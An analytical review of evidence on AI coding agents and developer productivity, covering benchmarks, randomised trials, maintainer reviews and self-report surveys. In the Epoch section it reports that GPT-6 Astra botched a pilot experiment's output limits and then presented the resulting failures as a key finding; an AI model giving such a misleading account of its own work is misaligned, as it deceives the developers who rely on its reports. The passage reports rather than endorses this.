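Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 projects in 23 fields that freelancers have already done for pay, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The index covers much more than code, so it doesn't isolate the coding tools. It is still strong evidence for both C1 and C2, because it compares agents with paid professionals on real work and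 the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

In the same month, Epoch AI reported an apparently opposite result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and no model met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

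Each percentage is the share of a marking scheme that the work met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports an earlier round, explains that a task scoring 65% still counts as a failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled a developer who trusted it.

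The two tests conflict less than their headline results make it seem. The Remote Labor Index counts complete successes across many kinds of project, while Epoch's test covers a handful of task types that depend on knowing how the organisation works. Epoch also removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and the staff now partly automate that work. The finding that no model passed any task is therefore partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks.

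Agents seem to fail in similar ways. A reader of Hong and colleagues noted that in the Remote Labor Index's first results, 45.6% of failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. The models in Epoch's test also did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

AI companies have also begun to publish results from their internal work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the success rate was 79% for checking on a model's training run but only 25% for complex programming of the systems that run finished models. If the two- to four-hour tasks were like METR's, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete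 far more than 46% of them. With *b* equal to 1, the formula above gives it a 93% chance of completing a three-hour task.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the lengths of task that agents complete 80% of the time and puts the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He uses Epoch's index to estimate indirectly what METR's measure would show. Impossible tasks could also distort the comparison, because if more than a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible as written, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate what agents can do, but his exact factors deserve little weight.

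### Passing the tests versus being accepted

Part of the gap between benchmark results and real work comes from how fixes are graded. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked for fairness, a fix only has to pass the automated tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks anything else.

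To measure the difference, METR (2026) paid four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, produced by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and METR did not tell them which changes were written by AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR counted a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%. On that scale, a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

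Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers graded them, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers' scores also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the evidence for this was weak, and the difference shrank when METR looked only at the leading models.

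Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted a barely larger share of changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with the older model now failed only on quality, an improvement that the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

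The study supports D1 for the tools of 2024 and 2025, with some caveats. The agents had one attempt each, while a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human changes, so some of what they call wrong is a matter of taste. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure of one half is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

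### What "useless" can still mean

An agent that matches paid professionals on two projects in five can do some skilled work. It can still be useless for someone's own job if their tasks resemble Epoch's, or if they can't tell which projects it got right.

Whether an agent saves time depends partly on how quickly the user can instruct it and check its work. Suppose a task takes a developer *T* minutes alone, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing it and checking its work take her *c* minutes whether or not it succeeds. If she discards the failed attempts and does those tasks herself, she spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes per task on average. She saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*.

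Take an agent that succeeds half the time at a task that would occupy a newcomer for five hours. The newcomer gains as long as instructing and checking take less than two and a half hours. A maintainer who is ten times faster needs only half an hour to do the task herself, so she loses time if they take more than 15 minutes. The agent's score is the same in both cases. (The sum leaves out the value of a half-right attempt, which would help her, and the cost of a mistake she misses, which could be much larger than the time saved.)

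AI models can score well on coding tests without making developers faster. In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR notes that experienced open-source developers in its first trial, during the same period, took longer to finish their work when they used AI.

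## Whether developers finish tasks faster: the randomised trials

METR's first trial is the strongest evidence for step D3 of the dismissal view, the claim that users of AI coding tools are no faster. Three trials of earlier tools had found sizeable gains. The trials differ in their tools, participants and kinds of work, and they don't all report results in the same unit, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

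Some trials measure how long a task takes and others count the tasks that people finish, and "faster" is used for both. If a tool halves the time per task, a developer can finish twice as many in the same hours, so "50% less time" and "100% more tasks" describe the same gain. In general, cutting the time per task by a fraction *s* increases the number of tasks a developer can finish by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*).

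### Three trials before the agents

The first trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), took place in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that returned either the requested page or the right error code. The task counted as finished when the code passed 12 automatic tests, which the participants could see. Pay was $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

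Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. The only four people who took more than five hours did not have Copilot, but the researchers report that the result holds without them.

Measured as tasks completed in the same time, this is a gain of 126%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls the 55% the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. The figure comes from one exercise, in which participants started from a nearly empty file and so had little existing code to understand. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the paper on METR's first trial, says that such a basic server probably resembles much of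 the code that language models learn from. Peng and two of the other three authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) used Peng's task as the basis for a harder one, closer to their Google colleagues' daily work. In the summer of 2024, 96 Google engineers had to add a service that recorded messages from a fictional product. The job involved ten files and 474 lines of existing code, which none of them had seen before. They had to learn this code and Google's standards for such a service, as well as write, edit and test their own code. Engineers in the AI group could use three features: autocomplete, one that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that turns a written request into a suggested edit.

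The engineers with AI took about 21% less time, after adjustment for seniority and other factors that affect speed. Paradis and colleagues describe their confidence interval as large and warn that the figure may not apply to other tools or later years.

Both of these trials gave people an artificial task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers developers doing their own jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random subset of its developers before the rest. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, and the economists analysed the data. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. Less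 experienced developers were more likely to take up the tool and gained more from it.

*Vibe Coding* describes this result as roughly half of Peng's, but the drop is much steeper when both are expressed in the same unit, from 126% more tasks to 26%. If the developers' hours didn't change, 26% more tasks means about 21% less time on each, which happens to match Google's figure.

Pull request counts can mislead even in a randomised trial, because a developer who splits one change into two doubles her count without doing any more work. If Copilot encourages people to split their changes, that alone will raise the count of the group using it. Becker and colleagues raise this fair objection to several field studies, though nobody has shown that splitting accounts for the 26%.

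The three trials are nonetheless good evidence against D3 for the autocomplete tools of 2022 to 2024. A supporter of D5, the charge that good news comes from sellers, could reply that companies that make AI tools were involved in all three. It is harder for a company to make its product look good in a randomised trial than in a survey, but the company can still choose a favourable task.

### METR's early-2025 trial

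Becker and colleagues wanted to study real work while defining in advance the tasks they would time. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add in a project they already worked on, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developer did the work, submitted a pull request, made any changes a reviewer asked for and reported the total time.

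One task was to fix a program that splits text into sentences. It had split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences, two of which were just an exclamation mark. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. A coin flip ruled out AI for this task, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

This design avoids the problem of split pull requests, because the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI. It also controls well for differences in skill, since each developer did some tasks with AI and some without.

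The developers knew their projects well, having worked on them for five years and made 1,500 commits on average. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average. The developers could use any AI tool, and most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models available between February and June 2025. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates Cursor's agent to November 2024 and Claude Code to February 2025, so interactive agents were only months old at the time.

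The effect that METR estimated is

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

A negative *S* means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, *S* was +19%, a slowdown, with an interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%, but METR adjusted this down because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

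Since the interval almost reaches zero, the trial is only moderate evidence that AI made these developers slower. It is much stronger evidence that AI didn't give them the gains that people expected. Before the results were known, economists had predicted 39% less time and machine-learning experts 38%, and both are far outside the interval. (The developers had predicted 24%, and afterwards still thought they had saved 20%.)

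### The researchers' 21 possible explanations

In principle, being allowed to use AI shouldn't slow developers down, because they can ignore it. A developer who knew when AI would waste her time wouldn't use it for those tasks, and would be at least as fast overall as she was without it. So the slowdown probably happened partly because the developers were too optimistic about AI, which is one of five factors that Becker and colleagues consider likely causes.

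The other four concern how well the tools suited the work. The developers already knew the code, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a project does something in an odd way.

Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, reviewing or cleaning up AI output (about 9% of their time) and waiting for it (4%). They were also idle a little more often.

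Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, including outdated models, cheating and unfamiliar editors. The developers mostly used leading models, and only three cases of cheating turned up in 54 recordings. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when they used AI.

That leaves ten factors whose effect is unclear. One is that developers may have accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier. Some said using AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Another is that AI may have led them to do more than the task required, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use it. But if that explained the slowdown, those who said their tasks had grown should have been slowed down more than the others, and they were slowed down less. The researchers caution that the trial was too small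 to test the factors one by one.

### Few people, familiar code, little practice

Having only sixteen developers mainly makes the estimate less precise, which the confidence interval already reflects. The bigger problem is that the sixteen may not represent developers in general. About a quarter of them were faster with AI, so the effect varied a good deal even within this group. Becker and colleagues suspected that developers who relied heavily on AI were less likely to sign up, a problem that became much worse in METR's next trial.

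The developers knew the code well, which limits how widely the result applies but doesn't make it wrong. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their findings are consistent with large gains on new projects or in code that the developer doesn't know.

The complaint that the developers had too little practice with the tools caused the most argument. Willison suggested that AI tools are much harder to learn than people expect, and that METR had measured developers who were still learning. Of the sixteen developers, 56% had never used Cursor, and the only one with more than 50 hours of experience with it was faster with AI.

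Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied that earlier trials had found gains among people with similar or less experience. For example, the only Copilot training Peng's participants received was a one-minute video. More than 90% of METR's developers had already used language models, and those who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The developers also showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

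Rush's reply isn't conclusive, because accepting a line of autocomplete takes less skill than directing an agent. He agreed that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, which the trial couldn't test. But he also pointed out that testing only experienced users could mislead, because developers who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it, which would make the tool seem more helpful even if it had not improved.

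### Why the trials disagree

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares Peng's result with METR's and attributes the difference to task complexity. Google's trial suggests that complexity explains at most part of it, because the task was fairly complex and the engineers still saved time.

| Trial | Tools | Work | Did developers know the code? | What counted as finished | Change in time per task |
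|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | A toy web server | No | Passing the tests | −56% (−89% to −21%) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's own tools, 2024 | A logging service | No | Passing the tests | −21% (large interval) |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2024 or earlier | Their own jobs | Probably, in most cases | A pull request | About −21% (−32% to −6%), converted from tasks completed |
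| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Their own open-source projects | Yes, very well | Changes made after review | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

Developers' familiarity with the code fits the trials' differing results better than complexity does. In both trials with artificial tasks, the code was new to all the developers, so an AI that could produce a plausible first draft saved them some reading. It could save the developers in METR's trial less of this work because they had read their code years earlier.

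Most developers at the companies that Cui and colleagues studied presumably knew their own code too, but perhaps they gained because few of them knew it as well as someone with 1,500 commits. The type of tool could also matter. A developer can dismiss a bad autocomplete suggestion in a second or two, but she may spend ten minutes instructing an agent and reading its work before finding out that it has failed.

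The standard for finished work also differs. METR's study of SWE-bench fixes showed that passing a set of tests is easier than satisfying a project's reviewers. In METR's trial, however, developers spent about as much time on reviewers' requests with AI as without it. If the AI's first drafts fell short of the projects' standards, the developers mostly fixed them before review.

No trial has varied these factors separately, so we can only guess how much each one matters. The comparison does rule out a single speed gain from AI that applies to every developer. D3 was false for Google's engineers in 2024 and, as far as anyone can tell, true for METR's developers in early 2025.

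### The late-2025 sequel

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when tools such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, some of whom worked on smaller and younger projects. The developers again chose their own tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. This time METR paid them $50 an hour. The trial covered more than 800 tasks.

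METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

The change from +19% to −18% is still striking. If the true effect had stayed the same, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about one in 40, according to a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. But six of the original sixteen developers didn't come back, and they may not have been typical.

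If familiarity and project size caused the original slowdown, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers, because their projects were smaller and younger. Their estimated gain was lower instead. This could be due to chance, since the intervals overlap so much, or to the two groups holding back different kinds of task.

METR considers the whole trial an unreliable guide to how AI affected these developers' speed. By late 2025, a growing number of developers were declining to take part because they were unwilling to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting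 used to Uber.

### How withheld tasks shrink the measured gain

A simple example shows how much this selection effect can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is

(70 × 10% + 30 × 60%) / 100 = 25%

Now suppose she withholds 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most. The trial receives 80 tasks, and the average saving on those is

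(70 × 10% + 10 × 60%) / 80 ≈ 16%

The coin flip can only balance the tasks that she submits, so its answer is right for those 80 tasks but wrong for her job as a whole.

A better tool can produce a worse trial result. If a new model raises the saving on the 30 tasks where the tool helps most from 60% to 90%, the true average saving becomes 34%. But if the developer is no longer willing to do any of those 30 by hand, she withholds them all, and the trial measures a saving of 10%. Someone who compared the two trials would conclude that the tool had become less useful.

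This is why METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Some of the trial's other flaws also bias the estimates downward. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they did finish would understate how long work takes without AI.

Other flaws could have biased the estimate in either direction. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with AI, which would make the measured gain too high if they had been less careful and too low if they had written extra tests. The lower pay may also have discouraged people without strong feelings about AI from taking part. METR's judgement that the true gain was larger is reasonable,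 but it rests partly on interviews, and the trial doesn't show how much larger the gain was.

The follow-up trial weakens D3 more than its wide confidence intervals suggest. The returning developers were from the group that had provided the best evidence for the claim, and within a year the estimate for them had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Developers who refused to work without AI may be wrong about how much time it saves them, but a trial that leaves them out can't show that AI saves nobody any time.

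### Comparing one AI tool with another

Researchers can get around the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the tool. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* summarises one such trial, by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, which makes the OpenHands agent. Twenty experienced Copilot users who were new to agents did some tasks with Copilot and others with OpenHands, in random order. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands, compared with 25% with Copilot. Among those who got a task right, using the agent roughly halved the effort.

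One of the two tools belonged to an organisation running the trial, and 20 people is again a small group. But the gap is large, and the participants had far more practice with the tool that performed worse. This gives some reason to doubt that agents help only people who have spent months learning to use them, at least for the kind of tasks the researchers chose.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 30 November 2026) describes a pilot experiment with a similar design but much newer models. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Participants all had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning, which means further training an existing AI model. METR tracked how fast the script became.

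People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR set the task, so participants could not hold back the jobs that suited AI best. AI enthusiasts also had no reason to stay away, because everyone got a capable model.

The result supports C2, the claim that the tools are improving fast. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, so the improvement came within the year. But the study was only a pilot, with a single task of a kind that suits AI unusually well. The goal was a number that a computer could measure, and participants could keep trying ideas until the number improved.

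A comparison between two models also can't test D3, because nobody worked without AI. If an unaided engineer would have needed 20 hours to reach the level in question, both models saved a great deal of time. If she would have needed only three hours, both models slowed the work down, even though Fable 5 was still 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6. The second case is hard to believe for a task like this one, but the pilot doesn't exclude it.

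The 1.8 also can't be multiplied with the earlier results, because it comes from a research task that METR picked, while the 18% saving from late 2025 comes from maintainers working on their own projects. Combining the two, and assuming that Opus 4.6 was at least as good as the tools of late 2025, would imply that developers with Fable 5 now work more than twice as fast as they would alone. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues that assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. A new model might make tuning a script nearly twice as fast but barely speed up fixing a bug caused by a decision made six years ago.

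Adding a group without AI to METR's pilot would show how much both models help on that one task. But volunteers would have to risk spending eight hours without AI, and many of the heaviest users would probably decline, as they did in 2025.

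## Why feeling faster is weak evidence of being faster

Developers who refuse to spend a day without AI clearly believe it helps them. According to step D5 of the dismissal view, people who report gains are selling the tools or deceiving themselves. To test this claim, we need to distinguish three kinds of gain. A perceived gain is the improvement a person thinks AI has given her. A speed gain is how much less time a given task takes with AI, and a value gain is how much more useful work she produces with it.

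METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, so the speed gain is large. But the dashboard matters little to her project, and without AI she might never have made one, so the value gain is small. In a survey about how much AI helps her, she may well think of the dashboard and report the speed gain.

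### One working day, three gains

*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) shows how much these figures can differ. Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and produces four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still splits her day evenly between the two, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

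The work she used to do in a day would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The work she now does in a day would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

| Measure | Pull requests take 30 minutes instead of an hour | Pull requests take one hour instead of five |
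|---|---|---|
| Speed gain on the tasks she did before AI | 33% | 67% |
| Value gain | 41% | 124% |
| Speed gain on the tasks she does now | 50% | 200% |

The figures move further apart as the tool improves, which makes a survey that asks only about speed harder to interpret. The order of the figures also depends on the engineer knowing how much AI helps with each task and dividing her time accordingly. METR notes that the order could reverse if she misjudges this.

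### A saving that developers only believed in

METR's early-2025 trial is one of the few studies that both measured AI's effect on developers' speed and asked them about it. The developers expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Their estimate was off by 39 percentage points, or between 22 and 59 given the trial's confidence interval.

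The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, both with and without AI (1 would be a perfect correlation). But the developers were wrong about how AI would affect the time their tasks took.

The developers couldn't easily correct this impression from experience, because each of them did each task only once. Someone who fixes a bug in 90 minutes with AI never finds out that she would have needed only 75 without it. Philipp Burckhardt, one of the participants, wrote afterwards that he liked to believe his productivity hadn't suffered, but that AI had "maybe even hampered" his efforts (quoted in Rogelberg 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*).

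People also sometimes underestimate how much time AI tools save them. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) points out that the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' Copilot trial did so.

### Why slower work can feel faster

People may judge time partly by effort. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,237 American adults and 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or summarising an article. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with a chatbot. The predictions for unaided work were accurate. People expected the chatbot to save more than a minute per task, but on average it made no significant difference to how long the tasks took. It did make the work feel easier, which the researchers suggest may be why people overestimate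 the time saved.

On one logic problem, people expected AI to save them over two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it. The chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow. A developer may have the same trouble reading an agent's account of a complicated change.

In a companion paper, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), the same team had some people do two tasks with a chatbot and others do them alone, then let everyone choose how to do the later tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster. But in another of the team's experiments, using the chatbot on similarly easy tasks made people about ten seconds slower.

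None of these tasks involved programming, and the people who made the predictions didn't do the tasks themselves. The experiments make it plausible that people mistake ease for speed, but we can't tell from them how large the error is on a two-hour bug fix.

Some weaker evidence comes from programming itself. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded students' brain activity, eye movements, skin response and heart rate as they coded. Two signals suggested that the students were less mentally engaged when they used AI, but each appeared in only one of the two tasks, and neither skin response nor heart rate distinguished coding with AI from coding without it. The paper also describes a 2022 experiment in which Copilot improved neither completion time nor success, yet 79% of participants preferred working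 with it.

Developers may also overlook some of the extra work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang et al., 2026) analysed two years of logs from 400 AI users and 400 non-users. The AI users wrote much more code, but they also deleted more and switched context more often. In a survey, 62 professionals reported higher productivity and little change in anything else. The survey was separate from the logs, so it can't show that any particular developer overlooked her own deletions.

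Still, people can like a tool without claiming that it saves them much time. Of 2,898 engineers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied with it despite saving only 30 minutes by their own estimate. Self-deception about speed is therefore a poor explanation for much of the tools' popularity.

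### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both kinds of gain. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

The median reported speed gain was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, including how long respondents would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median value gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x. On one of these questions, the median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

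AI can make people three times as fast while only slightly increasing the value of their work. METR describes someone who spends a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with the rest of her work, she can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast.

The value figures also have problems. METR designed two of the questions to give matching answers, since someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's work with it must produce half as much without AI, but the answers differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI or interest in it. The response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their professional contacts, so the sample leans towards people who know METR.

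METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They may have given more accurate answers because they knew about the perception gap, or they may have overcorrected for it. Their work might also suit AI less well, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI is especially valuable. METR leans weakly towards the first, but the survey can't distinguish between the four explanations.

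METR also examined the seven people who claimed a value gain of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted current agents had. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity. METR had too little information to judge the last two. It confirmed none of the seven claims, but the most extreme answers in a survey are also the most likely to be mistaken, so these cases are weaker evidence about the median answer.

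### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic sells Claude, so D5's warning applies to its staff. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. In August 2025, when the company's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive on average. They put the gain a year earlier at 20%.

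They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, that is about a sixth of everything they did. The extra work included exploratory work, scaling up projects, and building "nice-to-have" tools such as dashboards. Time savings varied widely. Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or understand its code. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

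Anthropic acknowledges that the answers weren't anonymous, that employees may have wanted to please, and that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. It also found that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code, and says this roughly corroborates the reported gain. But *Vibe Coding* notes that such a figure measures the volume of output. Fixing a string of minor annoyances raises the count even if nobody needed the fixes.

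The volume has since grown much larger. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. A July note from METR (2026) estimates what this means for a researcher who used to spend half her time coding. It assumes that

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times the code and no help with anything else, her output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't at all, even instant code would only double her output, by giving her twice as long for the rest of her job. Kwa, who wrote the note, says the conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

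### An upper bound from 5,305 transcripts

Researchers can examine what people did instead of asking them how much faster they are. *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (METR, 2026) studies 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026 by seven of METR's technical staff. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

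The results ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The person with the highest result ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

METR treats these figures as upper bounds on the real gains, for several reasons.

- The sessions include work that people did only because AI made it cheap. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI in a sample of eight tasks.
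- The sessions leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Someone who works four hours at 4 times her normal speed and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.
- Staff specialise, so they would have done many tasks faster than the experienced engineer the model imagined.
- The model usually gave longer times than people did when METR compared them on 34 examples. It sometimes counted abandoned work as a success.

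The time count may inflate the figures further, because it may leave out time a developer spends reading an agent's code without typing, even if that takes half an hour. But METR calls the bound "soft" because someone could gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, though it doubts its staff did.

When METR asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them, each gave a lower figure than the one estimated from their transcripts. An estimate based on records can therefore show a larger speedup than a self-report. Epoch AI made a similar estimate for the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex and also calls it an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

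### Refusing to work without AI

A developer's decision to withhold a task from METR's late-2025 trial is better evidence than a survey answer, because it meant giving up $50 an hour for work she had chosen herself. Suppose a developer values her time at $100 an hour, and a task would take her 2 hours with AI or 2.5 without. If she submits it and is randomly assigned to work without AI, she loses half an hour, worth $50, but METR pays her $125. She has no financial reason to withhold it. If the task would still take 2 hours with AI but 20 without, the same assignment means 18 extra hours of work, worth $1,800, and METR pays her only $1,000. So a developer who withholds a task purely to save time must expect AI to save her a lot of time.

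But she may have other reasons. METR reports that one developer from the first trial hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!" After that trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down on average. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain this. A tool that makes work less tiring can be worth using even if the work takes longer.

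METR also asked survey respondents what they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. This is weaker evidence than a refusal, since nobody had to pay. METR used a language model to estimate salaries, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their work, so even an honest answer could be far from what AI is worth to the employer.

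### No fixed discount for self-reports

We could correct self-reports if we knew how much they overstate the gains. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI-assisted tasks took 0.80 times as long as unaided ones, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's results by 1.5 would reduce the speed gain from 3 times to 2 times, and would put the change in value somewhere between a slight loss and a gain of a third.

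There is little reason to think this factor applies to other people, newer tools or questions about value. Peng's freelancers would need a correction in the opposite direction. Surveys tend to find larger gains than experiments, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, so some of the difference may reflect real improvement in the tools.

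D5 is therefore right that a widely shared impression of speed can be wrong, even about whether there is a gain at all. Agreement among the 80% of technology professionals who told DORA that AI had raised their productivity can't settle the question. But one developer expected to need 2 hours for a task with AI and 20 without, and an error as large as the one METR measured would not cancel out a saving that big. He would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for there to be no saving, and nobody knows whether he was, because he kept such tasks out of the trial.

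## Whether more code becomes more software

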